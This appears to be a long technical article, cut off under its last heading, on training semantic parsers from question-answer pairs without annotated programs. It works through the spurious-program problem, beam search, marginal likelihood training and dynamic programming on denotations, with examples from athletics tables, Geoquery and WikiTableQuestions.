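# Learning semantic parsers from denotations and the spurious program problem

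## Questions, programs and answers

Semantic parsing translates a sentence of ordinary language into a program that a computer can run. The sentence might be a question to a database, a command to a robot or a request to an electronic calendar. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) uses the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A semantic parser maps this question to a program that takes the prime numbers, keeps those below 10 and returns the largest. A computer then runs the program and gets 7.

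The parser receives a sentence, called the *utterance*, and produces an expression, called the *program*, which many papers call a logical form. The program runs on a *world*, which is the data the utterance is about, such as a table, a database, a description of an image or an arrangement of objects. The result is the *denotation*. For a question the denotation is usually the answer, and for an instruction it can be the state of the world after the instruction is carried out.

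The program represents the meaning of the question. As Liang points out, a person can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. Inferring the meaning from the answer is harder, because many questions have the answer 7, and someone who knows only that answer has learned very little about the word "largest".

### Who can label the examples

Early systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks, used hand-written rules that were hard to extend beyond one narrow subject. Researchers later collected many utterances, paired each with the right program, and fit a statistical model to the pairs. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) observes that only people who know the formal language can write these programs. Someone who labels utterances with answers instead needs to know only the answers.

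Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, built a large dataset out of such answers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write trivia questions about Wikipedia tables and, in a second task, to answer them from the tables. The workers did not need to know what a database query is. Pasupat and Liang kept an answer only if at least two workers agreed on it, which left about 69% of the questions. The dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables.

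Writing programs for the same questions required annotators who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, had two SQL experts go through 14,149 of the training questions. The experts could write a query for 81.1% of them. Some of the rest had no single answer, and some, such as which team has the most consecutive wins, were hard to express in SQL. In a pilot trial, one expert accepted the other's query only 70.4% of the time before they discussed it. Each query took 33.9 seconds on average.

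The argument that answers are cheaper to collect than programs is weaker than it may sound. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, built an interface that lets an annotator assemble a program from menus, and had one expert label 50 questions with both programs and answers. Programs took 21 seconds each and answers took 82, partly because a simple question can have many right answers, and listing them all is slower than writing the program that computes them. The crowd workers who had originally answered those questions got only 66% of them completely right. The same system also did better when trained on programs, giving exactly the right set of answers to 63.9% of test questions, compared with 58.8% when trained on answers.

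But the annotators whom Yih and colleagues recruited all knew the design of Freebase, the database in question, and the questions were mostly simple. What answers really offer is a much larger supply of people who can provide them. (There are halfway houses. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes a system that explains candidate queries to people who could not have written one, so that they can pick the right one.)

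Training on utterances and denotations alone is called *weak supervision*. The learner sees the question, the world and the answer, and has to infer the program, which is therefore *latent*. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011) describes the program in this setting as "a means towards an end".

### The athletics table

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, work through a question about a table that holds these athletics results:

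| Year | Event | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 1st | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 11th | 46.62 | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 1st | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 7th | 180.32 | China |

The utterance is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the labelled answer is Thailand. A program that does what the question asks has three steps:

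1. Find the rows whose position is 1st. These are the rows for 2003 and 2007.
2. Of those rows, take the one furthest down the table. This is the row for 2007.
3. Return the venue of that row, which is Thailand.

In the formal language that Pasupat and Liang use, the whole program is `R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)`. From the inside out, `Position.1st` finds the first-place rows, `argmax` picks the one with the highest `Index` (the row number), and `R[Venue]` looks up that row's venue.

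Replacing `Index` with `Time` gives the program that Pasupat and Liang use as their example of a wrong one. It takes the first-place row with the longest time. The two candidates have times of 46.69 and 182.05, so it picks the row for 2007 and also returns Thailand. A cruder program could skip the first-place filter, look for the longest time in the whole table, and get the same answer. Both succeed because the last win happened to be in a relay, and the relays in this table take far longer than the 400m races. Odder programs also return Thailand, such as one that takes the year in the last row, subtracts 1 and looks up the venue for 2007.

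All of these programs are *consistent*, meaning that their denotation matches the labelled answer. A program that returned the venue of the earliest first-place finish would be inconsistent, because it would give Finland. A consistent program is *correct* if it also expresses what the utterance means, and *spurious* if it does not. One utterance can have several correct programs. For example, if the table lists its years in order, picking the first-place row with the latest year is as good a reading as picking the lowest first-place row.

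With only this table and this answer, nothing distinguishes the correct program from the spurious ones. A different table can. Pasupat and Liang made an altered version by redrawing the cells within each column while keeping the years in order:

| Year | Event | Position | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | relay | 7th | 46.62 | Finland |
| 2003 | 400m | 1st | 180.32 | Germany |
| 2005 | relay | 1st | 47.12 | China |
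| 2007 | relay | 7th | 182.05 | Hungary |

Four programs that agreed on the original table now return four different venues:

| Program | Original table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Venue of the last first-place row | Thailand | China |
| Venue of the first-place row with the longest time | Thailand | Germany |
| Venue of the row with the longest time | Thailand | Hungary |
| Venue of the first relay row | Thailand | Finland |

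A person who answers the question from the altered table will say China, and only the first program returns that answer. Pasupat and Liang turned this observation into a method for filtering out spurious programs. The alteration has to make correct and spurious programs return different answers. Replacing the word "Thailand" with "Kenya" in the original table would not help, because all four programs would return Kenya.

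### Training a parser that never sees a program

Most of these parsers are probabilistic. Given an utterance and a world, such a parser assigns a probability to each candidate program and, when used, runs the most probable one. The probabilities depend on numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

Liang's question about primes illustrates this on a small scale. Suppose the parser has one rule that translates "largest" as the maximum of a set and another that translates it as the minimum. The second rule is wrong, but nothing in an untrained parser favors the first. Each rule has a weight, and if the weights are equal, the two resulting programs each get a probability of 0.5. If training raises the first weight to +1 and lowers the second to −1, the program that takes the maximum gets about 0.88 and the other about 0.12.

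An annotated program would show directly which rule to favour. Without one, the learner runs both programs and compares the results with the label. The maximum of the primes below 10 is 7 and the minimum is 2, so only the maximum program matches the label 7. If the question had been about the largest prime less than 3, both programs would have returned 2, and the example would have given no reason to prefer either rule.

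When several programs are consistent, a common approach is to raise their total probability. Liang gives an example with four candidates, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The second and third return the labelled answer, so training pushes the parser towards giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the others zero, whether or not either of the two is correct.

Another way to set up the same problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, treat the writing of a program as a series of decisions with a single reward at the end. The reward is *binary*: 1 if the finished program returns the labelled result and 0 if it does not. (Clarke and colleagues had trained a parser on yes-or-no feedback in 2010, as Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021), in *Toward Code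 Generation*, recount.)

A binary reward gives no credit for being close. On the athletics table, the program that finds the *earliest* first-place finish selects the right rows and returns the right kind of value. Its only error is taking the first of those rows instead of the last, so it returns Finland and receives a reward of 0. The program that returns the venue of the first relay receives a reward of 1, even though it matches almost nothing in the question.

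### Search and spuriousness

Weak supervision therefore makes learning harder in two ways, which *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) calls search and spuriousness.

Search is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. One of the worlds that Guu and colleagues study contains only a row of people in coloured hats and shirts, with instructions for moving them around, yet a sequence of five instructions allows more than 10<sup>15</sup> well-formed programs. A learner can't run them all to see which ones return the right result.

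The usual compromise is *beam search*. On the athletics table, it would start from small pieces such as `1st`, `Position`, `Venue` and `Time`, and combine them into larger ones such as `Position.1st`. The parser scores these partial programs, keeps a fixed number of the best (Liang gives 200 as typical) and discards the rest. It then extends those it kept, and repeats the process until it reaches a size limit. The learner then runs the finished programs and checks which of them return the labelled answer.

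This makes the search feasible, but it can discard the correct program. If `Position.1st` scores badly in an early round and is dropped, the three-step program above can never appear, however well it would have scored once complete. The labelled answer can't prevent this, because the learner compares only finished programs with it. The scores also come from the parser's own parameters, which are least reliable at the start of training, when finding programs to learn from is most important.

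Spuriousness is a problem even when the search succeeds. Guu and colleagues give an instruction in which "the man in the yellow hat" moves to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program selects the person with the yellow hat and moves him to the place left of the person with the blue shirt. A spurious program selects the person with the red shirt and moves him to position 1. In that scene, both programs move the same man to the same place, so both earn the full reward. A parser that learns from the spurious program will associate the words "man in the yellow hat" with red shirts, and it will move the wrong person in a scene where someone else wears red.

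A wrong program is more likely to return the right answer by chance when there are fewer possible answers. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) shows four candidate programs for a statement whose correct denotation is True. All four return True, but only one expresses the statement's meaning. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) describes such programs as noise in the training signal. This is reasonable, but "noise" may suggest errors that average out over many examples. If the last win in most athletics tables also had the longest time, the errors would be systematic, and more such data would strengthen the association between "last" and the longest time.

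Reducing one of these two difficulties can also make the other worse. A designer can make the search easier by restricting which programs the parser may build, for instance by allowing a sum only when the question contains a word like "total". But the parser may then be unable to express the correct program for many questions. Pasupat and Liang loosened such restrictions to cover more questions, and found that the larger space of programs also contained many more spurious ones.

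## The first parsers trained on answers, 2010 to 2013

Geoquery is a set of 880 questions about US geography, with a small database of facts and a program for every question. Researchers had used it since the 1990s to test parsers trained on those programs. In *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response*, Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010) hid the programs from the learner to see how well it could do without them. For each question, the learner generated a program, ran it on the database and received +1 if the answer was right or −1 if it was wrong. For "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", any program that returned New Mexico received +1.

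Any user could have given this verdict, but the experiment used a script. Clarke and colleagues obtained the right answers by running Geoquery's programs, so every question had at least one program that produced the labelled answer. Later datasets, such as WikiTableQuestions, lacked this guarantee.

### A verdict instead of a program

Clarke and colleagues' parser chooses among candidates, each made up of a program and an *alignment*, which records the words that go with each symbol in the program. In the question about Texas, the correct alignment links "borders" to the function `next_to`. The parser measures features of each candidate, such as how similar a word is to the usual names of the symbol aligned with it. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the candidate with the highest total. Learning means finding good weights, which is hard with a +1 or a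 −1 because a program results from many small decisions and the number applies to all of them together.

Clarke and colleagues tried two ways of using the verdicts. Their *Direct* algorithm turns the problem into ordinary classification:

1. For every training question, find the highest-scoring program, run it, and store its features together with the verdict.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the accepted programs from the rejected ones.
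3. Use the classifier's weights as the parser's new weights, and start again. Stop when a round adds no new examples.

The *Aggressive* algorithm discards rejected programs. When a program earns a +1, the algorithm stores it as the target for that question, as if an expert had written it, and then adjusts the weights so that the target outscores every other candidate. With better weights, the parser answers more questions correctly in the next round, which supplies more targets. Each question has at most one target, and a newly accepted program replaces the old one.

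Trained on 250 questions and tested on 250 others, Direct answered 69.2% correctly and Aggressive 73.2%. The same parser reached 80.4%, only about seven points more than Aggressive, when it learned from annotated programs for the 250 training questions instead of right-or-wrong feedback.

Clarke and colleagues argue that a +1 carries more information than Direct uses. If one program is right, all of its competitors should score lower, including those the parser has never run. This argument holds as long as the accepted program is correct. But New Mexico is also the neighbour of Texas with the highest mountain, so a program that looks for the highest point returns the same answer. If the parser proposes that program, Aggressive makes it the target and lowers the score of the correct program along with the other competitors. Direct would make a smaller mistake, adding the spurious program to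 the good examples without treating the correct one as a bad example.

The Aggressive algorithm treats any program that gives the right answer as correct. Clarke and colleagues kept rejected programs out of its training set because they would add noise, but nothing similar keeps out wrong programs that happen to give the right answer. The test scores don't reveal these programs either, because they measure only whether the answers are right.

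### Summing over the programs that work

Clarke's algorithms find a good example only when the highest-scoring program gives the right answer, so the parser has to be fairly good before it starts learning. Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein removed this requirement in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*. Their parser learns from a question if any of the candidate programs it has found returns the labelled answer.

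Liang, Jordan and Klein represent programs as trees. The program for "major city in California" has `city` at its root, with one branch to `major` and another through `loc` (for location) to California. Such trees closely resemble a *dependency parse*, a diagram that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The researchers chose this design partly to make the search easier, since equivalent programs in the more usual notation of formal semantics can become very complicated.

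The parser assigns a probability to each candidate program *z* for a question *x*:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*)) / Σ<sub>*z′*</sub> exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z′*))

Here φ(*x*, *z*) is a list of feature counts, θ is the list of their weights, and θ · φ(*x*, *z*) is the score. The denominator sums over all the candidates so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a *log-linear* model because the logarithm of the probability is the score minus a constant. The journal version of *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* works through the phrase "states that border Texas". In the trained model, the feature linking the word "states" to the predicate `state` has a weight of 3.26, and the feature for inserting `border` where the word "that" stands has a weight of 3.04. With its other features included, the program's total score is 13.18.

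Training maximises this quantity:

*O*(θ) = Σ<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> log [ Σ<sub>*z* returns *y*</sub> *p*(*z* | *x*) ] − λ‖θ‖²

For each question, the inner sum adds the probabilities of all the programs that return the labelled answer *y*. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these totals over the training questions, and the last term discourages very large weights. Statisticians call the inner sum a *marginal* likelihood because it sums over an unobserved variable, the program. Training a parser to maximize this likelihood is called *maximum marginal likelihood* (MML) training, which later researchers compared with the policy gradients of reinforcement learning.

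Apart from the penalty, each update moves the weights by the average feature counts among the consistent programs minus the average among all the candidates. Both averages weight each program by its current probability. If the feature that links "largest" to size appears more often on average in the consistent programs than in all the candidates, its weight rises. A spurious program contributes to the first average in the same way as a correct one, and contributes more if the parser already gives it a high probability.

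The inner sum is also the hard part to compute. The features depend only on small pieces of a tree, so a sum over *all* the candidate trees can be computed efficiently by reusing the results for those pieces. But whether a tree returns Alaska depends on the whole tree, so Liang, Jordan and Klein used beam search, keeping at most 100 partial trees for each stretch of the question.

This creates a circular problem, because the parser needs good weights to find good candidates and good candidates to learn good weights. Their solution alternates between search and optimisation, starting with all weights at zero. The parser runs a beam search on every training question, and an optimiser then fits the weights to the candidates found, skipping any question with no consistent candidate. The new weights guide the next beam search, and the cycle runs five times.

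The first search has almost no guidance, and on the geography questions it found a consistent program for only 29% of the training set. Learning from those questions improved the weights enough to raise the figure to 66%, and the next few rounds raised it to 95%. Liang, Jordan and Klein describe this as bootstrapping from easy questions, which the current parser can answer "using any tree", to harder ones. The percentages count consistent programs, so some of these early successes may have been spurious.

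The final results were better than those of parsers trained on programs. With 600 training questions, the system answered 91.1% of the 280 test questions in GEO (Geoquery), against 88.9% for the best earlier parser. On JOBS, a set of 640 questions about job advertisements, it reached 95.0%. For these results, the system used *prototype words*, one hand-picked word for each of 22 predicates in GEO and 5 in JOBS, such as "large" for size. Without them, the scores were 88.6% on GEO and 91.4% on JOBS.

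The comparison needs some care because most of the earlier parsers were scored on their programs, while this one was scored on its answers. The best earlier parser scored about the same either way (88.2% of its programs and 88.9% of its answers were right), but it had learned from programs. The journal version of *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* acknowledges that a parser trained on answers may not have high program accuracy even if its answer accuracy is high. At test time, the parser also adds up the probabilities of all the programs that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total, so a spurious program can help it get a question right.

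### The job database

JOBS came with its own database, but Liang, Jordan and Klein replaced it. When they ran the annotated programs on the original, close to half of the answers were empty. An empty answer is nearly useless for learning. If every Java job in the database is with IBM, a correct program for "Are there any jobs using Java that are not with IBM?" returns nothing, but so does every other program whose criteria no job meets.

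Their replacement had 100 invented jobs. Each possible value, such as the company IBM or the language Java, was added to each job independently with probability 0.8. A program that returns the jobs at IBM and one that returns the jobs using Java would both include a given job with probability 0.64 and both exclude it with probability 0.04, so they agree about it with probability 0.68. They return the same answer only if they agree about all 100 jobs, which has probability 0.68<sup>100</sup>, or about 2 in 10<sup>17</sup>.

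As the journal version acknowledges, the result isn't a realistic job market, since one job can have several employers. The purpose was to make a right answer good evidence of a right program. The 95.0% was therefore obtained on data where programs with different meanings rarely return the same answer, and it would be unwise to expect the same result on a database compiled for another purpose.

GEO kept its real database, and a coincidence in it misled the parser into learning that "sparse" refers to elevation. Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest elevation, so a program that looks for the highest state gives the right answer to a question about the sparsest one. More questions about the sparsest state would only have reinforced the error, since the database was the same for all of them.

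### What the word lists contributed

Mistakes like this were probably rarer than in a less restricted system. GEO's questions use only 280 different words and average 8.5 words in length. Its query language has only a few dozen predicates, not counting place names. More importantly, both parsers' designers supplied rules that excluded most possible programs before learning began.

Clarke and colleagues wrote a lexicon with an average of 1.42 words for each function. For `next_to`, it listed "borders", "next" and "adjacent". For words outside the lexicon, the parser used WordNet, a database of related English words. It also applied type constraints, such as one that allows only rivers to have a length. These aids left about 13 possible symbols for each word. Clarke and colleagues also set the initial weights by hand, and with these weights alone the parser answered 22.2% of the training questions.

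Liang, Jordan and Klein's system needed less help, about 0.5 words per predicate by the same measure. They listed words for general operations, such as "most" for taking a maximum, and used parts of speech for the rest. In the basic version, any common noun could stand for any of 21 predicates, including `city`, `river`, `population` and `elevation`, and the parser had to learn which noun went with which predicate. It could insert a few predicates, such as `loc`, without a corresponding word in the question. But it could use a place name only if the name appeared in the question, except for the United States.

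A parser with the rule about names could not have built the earlier program that answered the athletics question by finding the first relay in the table, because the question does not contain the word "relay". A parser that needs a word for each arithmetical operation also could not have subtracted 1 from the year in the last row.

A type filter removed further candidates. It discarded a program that compared a state with the number 3, since this makes no sense in any world. It kept a program for the states that border Alaska, since the answer is empty only because of geography.

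None of these rules excluded the wrong reading of "sparse". In the basic version, an adjective could stand for elevation or density, and both are numerical properties of a state, so the types matched either way. The list of prototype words resolves the ambiguity with a handwritten entry that ties "sparse" to low density.

The rules also led to errors. Liang, Jordan and Klein examined 34 errors from one development run and traced eight to the software that labels parts of speech. In a question beginning "What states border states", it labelled the first "states" as a verb. Verbs triggered no predicates, so the parser could not build the correct program.

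*Confidence Driven Unsupervised Semantic Parsing* (Goldwasser, Reichart and colleagues, 2011) gives the best evidence of how much this kind of knowledge contributed. It used the same design as Clarke and colleagues, with the same constraints and a lexicon of the same size, but without the answers. The parser trained on its own predictions, using confidence scores to choose which ones to learn from. One score was high when the parser had often made the same combinations of predicates for the same words elsewhere. Another penalised programs with unusually many or few predicates for the length of the question.

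This parser reached 66.4%. All of the following results are for GEO, with 250 test questions:

| System | Learned from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Its own predictions | 66.4% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Direct | Verdicts on answers | 69.2% |
| Clarke and colleagues, Aggressive | Verdicts on answers | 73.2% |
| Clarke and colleagues, supervised | Annotated programs | 80.4% |
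| Liang, Jordan and Klein, basic word list | Answers | 84.0% |
| Liang, Jordan and Klein, with prototype words | Answers | 87.6% |

Goldwasser and colleagues report 22.2% for their own parser before training, so self-training without any answers supplied about 44 of the 51 points that separate an untrained parser from the Aggressive one. They take the small remaining gap as a sign that confidence can largely replace the verdicts. Confidence may explain part of the result, but a version that learned from *all* its predictions, good and bad, still got 65.6%, though it did use confidence to choose which round's weights to keep. It seems more likely that the lexicon and the constraints had already made the correct reading the most common pattern in the predictions, so even indiscriminate training strengthened it.

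The answers still contributed to learning. Liang, Jordan and Klein supplied fewer words than Clarke and colleagues and got better results, even compared with the version of Clarke's parser that learned from programs. When they removed the features that connect words with predicates, accuracy on development questions fell from 84.7% to 23.1%. The parser had learned most of those connections. The hand-written rules gave each word a short list of possible meanings, and the answers were often enough to pick the right one. But in the journal version of their paper, Liang, Jordan and Klein call the search "hopelessly intractable" without these lists.

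### Other signals and larger databases

A program can be checked against things other than an answer. Krishnamurthy and Mitchell (2012), in *Weakly Supervised Training of Semantic Parsers*, used no labelled questions, only sentences from the web and facts from Freebase, a large database of general knowledge. For each pair of entities, such as Sacramento and California, they collected the sentences that mention both. They assumed that, for each relation Freebase lists between the two, at least one of these sentences expresses it, and they trained the parser to find those relations and no others.

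This assumption allows many wrong readings. In one of Krishnamurthy and Mitchell's examples, a rule for building the lexicon takes the sentence "Sacramento governs California" and creates an entry in which "governs" means "is located in", because the database contains that relation between the two places. They therefore added a second constraint, which required the parser's analysis of a sentence to agree with a dependency parse produced by existing software.

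They tested the parser on 50 phrases such as "capital of Russia", using 77 Freebase relations, and scored the programs rather than just their answers. The parser produced the correct program for 56% of the phrases. Of the phrases for which it produced any program, it got 80% right. Without the grammatical constraint, these figures fell to 32% and 45%. The constraint used information unrelated to the database and removed many wrong programs, but the parser still tended to confuse a city's being in a country with its being the capital of that country. Both relations connect a city with a country, and every capital satisfies both.

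In *Bootstrapping Semantic Parsers from Conversations* (2011), Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer trained a parser on conversations between people and a dialogue system. When such a system misunderstands someone, it can ask them to clarify or reword, and the rest of the conversation then contains evidence of what they meant. The training method scored each candidate meaning by how well it fit the conversation and learned a grammar without any annotated meanings.

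Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, studied navigation instructions, where a learner can carry out its interpretation and compare the result with what a person did. As with training on answers, a wrong interpretation can still produce the right result. If a chair stands two steps ahead, "walk to the chair" and "walk two steps" lead to the same place. To help with this, their model takes account of the surroundings, which limit what an instruction could plausibly refer to.

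Word lists were much harder to write by hand for Freebase than for GEO, because Freebase covers a huge range of subjects and its predicates often don't correspond to ordinary words. Kwiatkowski, Choi and colleagues (2013) give the example of "daughter" in *Scaling Semantic Parsers with On-the-fly Ontology Matching*. Freebase has no such relation, only facts about parenthood and gender, so a parser must combine the two. Their parser learns to resolve such mismatches between the language of a question and the structure of the database.

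Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, also trained their parser on answers, but they automated the word list by using Freebase and a large collection of text to build a rough mapping from phrases to predicates. For predicates that no phrase in the question suggests, they added an operation called *bridging*, which proposes candidates based on the neighbouring predicates in the program. Bridging serves the same purpose as the few predicates that Liang, Jordan and Klein let their parser insert, but it chooses from far more predicates. On a set of Freebase questions compiled by Cai and Yates, the parser did better than Cai and Yates's own, although it was trained without annotated programs.

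Berant and colleagues also released WebQuestions, a larger set of questions with answers from Freebase. Yih and colleagues later added programs to it and called the result WebQSP. They found that many of the original answers, which crowd workers had supplied, were not completely right. A parser that learns from such data can therefore be rewarded for a wrong program or marked wrong for a correct one.

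## Searching for programs that give the right answer

The word lists that made search manageable on Geoquery were written for one small database with a few dozen predicates. WikiTableQuestions has 3,929 different column headers, and Pasupat and Liang used separate tables for training and testing, so a parser has to answer questions about columns that were not in its training data. No one can write a lexicon for those columns in advance. The questions also require many kinds of operation. When Pasupat and Liang sorted 200 of them by hand, only 13.5% needed only a value lookup. About a quarter needed a superlative such as "last" or "most", a fifth needed arithmetic or a combination of sets, and their parser could not build a program to answer another fifth.

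### How fast the programs multiply

A parser builds a program by combining smaller ones, and every extra step multiplies the number of possible programs. One kind of step goes from a set of rows to their values in some column, and another goes from a value back to the rows that contain it. Each step can use any of the athletics table's five columns, so there are 25 ways to take two steps and 390,625 ways to take eight.

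Many of these chains return nothing, and few of the rest are meaningful. *Macro Grammars and Holistic Triggering for Efficient Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, Pasupat and Liang, 2017) gives an example of a program run on a table of medals. The program finds the nation with two bronze medals, takes its number of gold medals, finds the nation whose *rank* is that number, and returns that nation's silver medals. Hardly anyone would ask for this, but the program runs and returns a small number, which may well be the answer to another question about the table.

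In a large database, ambiguous words have a similar effect. Berant and Liang (2015), in *Imitation Learning of Agenda-based Semantic Parsers*, counted the programs for "what city was abraham lincoln born in" on Freebase. The possible readings of "city", "lincoln" and "born" alone give 362 × 391 × 20 combinations, or about 2.8 million. Even after removing combinations with incompatible types, the parser could build more than a million complete programs.

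### The floating parser

Pasupat and Liang's 2015 system for WikiTableQuestions is a *floating parser*. It ties names, numbers and dates to words in the question, but it can add columns and operations at any point, even if no word suggests them. In the athletics question, "1st" is the only word that directly supplies part of the correct program. The parser adds `Position`, `Venue`, `Index` and `argmax` without tying them to words, and it has to learn in training that "last" makes `argmax` more likely.

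The parser builds programs in order of size. It groups partial programs by size and by *category* (a set of rows, for example, or a single number) and keeps the 200 highest-scoring ones in each group. It also throws out programs that can't be useful, such as those that return an empty list or look for the largest item in a set of one. This saves time and leaves more room in each group for better ones.

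The floating parser answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly. At least one of its candidate programs returned the right answer for 76.6% of them, but this figure overstates how well the search worked. Pasupat and Liang tried to write programs by hand for 200 questions and succeeded for 79% of them. The trained parser's candidates included the hand-written program for only 53.5% of the 200. In some of the other cases the parser may have found a correct program in a different form, but in many it had probably found only spurious ones.

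Even if the beam keeps `Position.1st` in the early rounds, it can still drop the larger piece `argmax(Position.1st, Index)` later. The parser ranks these pieces before the finished programs' answers are available, so it can't yet use features of the answer, such as whether it is a number, as answers to "how many" questions usually are.

Different programs that select the same row make this worse, because each takes up a separate place in the beam. In 2016 Pasupat and Liang adopted more general rules that let a program use a value the question does not mention if its column has few distinct values, as `Event` does. The parser can then build `argmin(Event.relay, Index)`, which selects the first relay in the table. This is the same row as the last win. If the beam has room for only one of the two programs and the relay program scores higher, the parser loses the correct one, although both lead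 to Thailand.

### Grouping programs by their results

Pasupat and Liang avoided this loss with *dynamic programming on denotations* (DPD). Many programs have the same denotation, so there are far fewer denotations than programs, and the gap widens as programs get longer. DPD therefore sorts partial programs into cells by category, size and denotation, and does the work for each cell only once.

This is valid only if the result of every operation depends only on the denotations of its arguments. Looking up a venue meets this condition, because the venue of the 2007 row is Thailand no matter how the program found the row. A rule that returned the longer of two programs would violate it, because programs with the same denotation can differ in length.

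In the athletics example, the basic pieces have size 0 and each rule adds 1. `Position.1st` therefore has size 1, selecting its last row takes three more rules, and looking up the venue brings the size to 5. These are some of the cells:

| Size | Denotation | Programs in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rows for 2003 and 2007 | `Position.1st` |
| 1 | Rows for 2007 and 2008 | `Event.relay` |
| 4 | Row for 2003 | `argmin(Position.1st, Index)` |
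| 4 | Row for 2007 | `argmax(Position.1st, Index)` and `argmin(Event.relay, Index)` |
| 4 | Row for 2008 | `argmax(Event.relay, Index)` |
| 5 | Finland | Venue of the 2003 row |
| 5 | Thailand | Venue of the 2007 row, found in either way |
| 5 | China | Venue of the 2008 row |

With a size limit of 5, the algorithm works like this:

1. In a first pass, it builds programs in order of size and keeps only one per cell. If the cell for the 2007 row already holds the first relay when the last win arrives, the algorithm discards the last win. It then looks up the venue of the 2007 row once and gets Thailand.
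2. It goes to the cells that contain the labelled answer and works backwards, listing every combination of cells and rules that leads there. The list includes combinations whose programs it discarded. The rows for 2003 and 2008 lead only to Finland and China, so their cells drop out.
3. In a second pass, it fills the remaining cells again, this time keeping every program. The Thailand cell now holds both the venue of the last win and the venue of the first relay.

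DPD keeps the correct program even though the first pass discarded it. It also keeps the spurious one, because both return the labelled answer and DPD applies no other test. Pasupat and Liang used a limit of 7 in their experiments, which allows stranger programs. One of them finds the *first* win, moves down two rows and returns the venue, which is again Thailand.

The first pass created an average of about 153,000 cells per question over the 14,152 training questions. Only about 2,000 led to the labelled answer, so the second pass could ignore 98.7% of the cells. Pasupat and Liang also tried to write programs by hand for 300 questions and checked the results against them. DPD generated the hand-written program for 76% of the questions, compared with 53.7% for beam search guided by a trained parser.

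DPD finds *every* consistent program that its rules can build within the size limit. If the hand-written program is missing, then either the rules cannot build it or it exceeds the size limit. Beam search could also miss the program by dropping it during the search. Pasupat and Liang could not write a program for 16% of the 300 questions. Some of these questions required common sense, such as knowing that a quarter-final is better than the round of 16.

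The method depends on keeping the number of denotations manageable. Pasupat and Liang limited most unions to pairs of entities because arbitrary unions would produce too many different sets. Some of the questions that DPD missed needed such unions, and others needed addition or a program of size greater than 7. Partial programs can return far more sets from a large database like Freebase than from a table with a few dozen rows. Pasupat and Liang suggest that larger databases might need a coarser grouping that would put some different denotations in the same cell.

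### Training on programs found in advance

DPD needs the labelled answer, so it can't answer new questions, but it can prepare training data for a parser that can. This became useful when researchers began building parsers from neural networks, which generate a program piece by piece. Earlier parsers could produce hundreds of candidates for a question, run them all and learn from the consistent ones. With a neural network, learning from so many candidates at every training step takes too much computation.

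In *Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables*, Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner (2017) ran dynamic programming on denotations (DPD) before training. It often found thousands of programs that gave the right answer to a question, and they kept the 100 shortest. Training raised the total probability of these programs. The search during training only had to consider these programs, so a beam of five was enough.

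Krishnamurthy and colleagues also narrowed the network's choices as it writes a program. At each step, the parser chooses only among rules that produce the type of expression required next, such as a set of rows or a number. On development questions, this parser reached 42.7%, against 31.3% for a version that wrote programs one symbol at a time without types. Only 7.4% of the untyped parser's programs failed to run, so preventing broken programs can't explain the whole difference. They suspect that the untyped network uses part of its capacity to learn the types.

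On the test questions, a single parser reached 43.3% accuracy and a combination of five reached 45.9%. Training on the shortest programs worked fairly well, although it is a crude way to select data because a long question may need a long program. Training on only the shortest program gave 39.7% accuracy on the development questions, and training on the 50 shortest gave 43.1%.

Even if the search finds every program that gives the right answer, the learner must still decide which ones are correct. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) makes this point by comparing training on annotated programs with training on answers alone. With annotated programs, the search only has to find wrong programs that score highly, so that training can lower their scores. With answers alone, it also has to guess which program is right.

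Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Logical Parsing from Natural Language Based on a Neural Translation Model*, measured how often such guesses were right. They used DPD on spoken-style arithmetic, such as "five plus three times two", with numbers from one to five, where many expressions share an answer. Their system compared each phrase with seven solved examples, kept the expressions that best fitted the most similar example, and let the neural network choose among those. Only about 45% of the expressions it chose for training were correct. The trained network still gave the right answer for 72.7% of test phrases in the simpler of two notations, compared with 100% when it learned from the correct expressions. One of its errors was to turn "five plus three times four" into 5 + (4 × 3), which puts the numbers in the wrong order but still gives 17.

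### Searching over states

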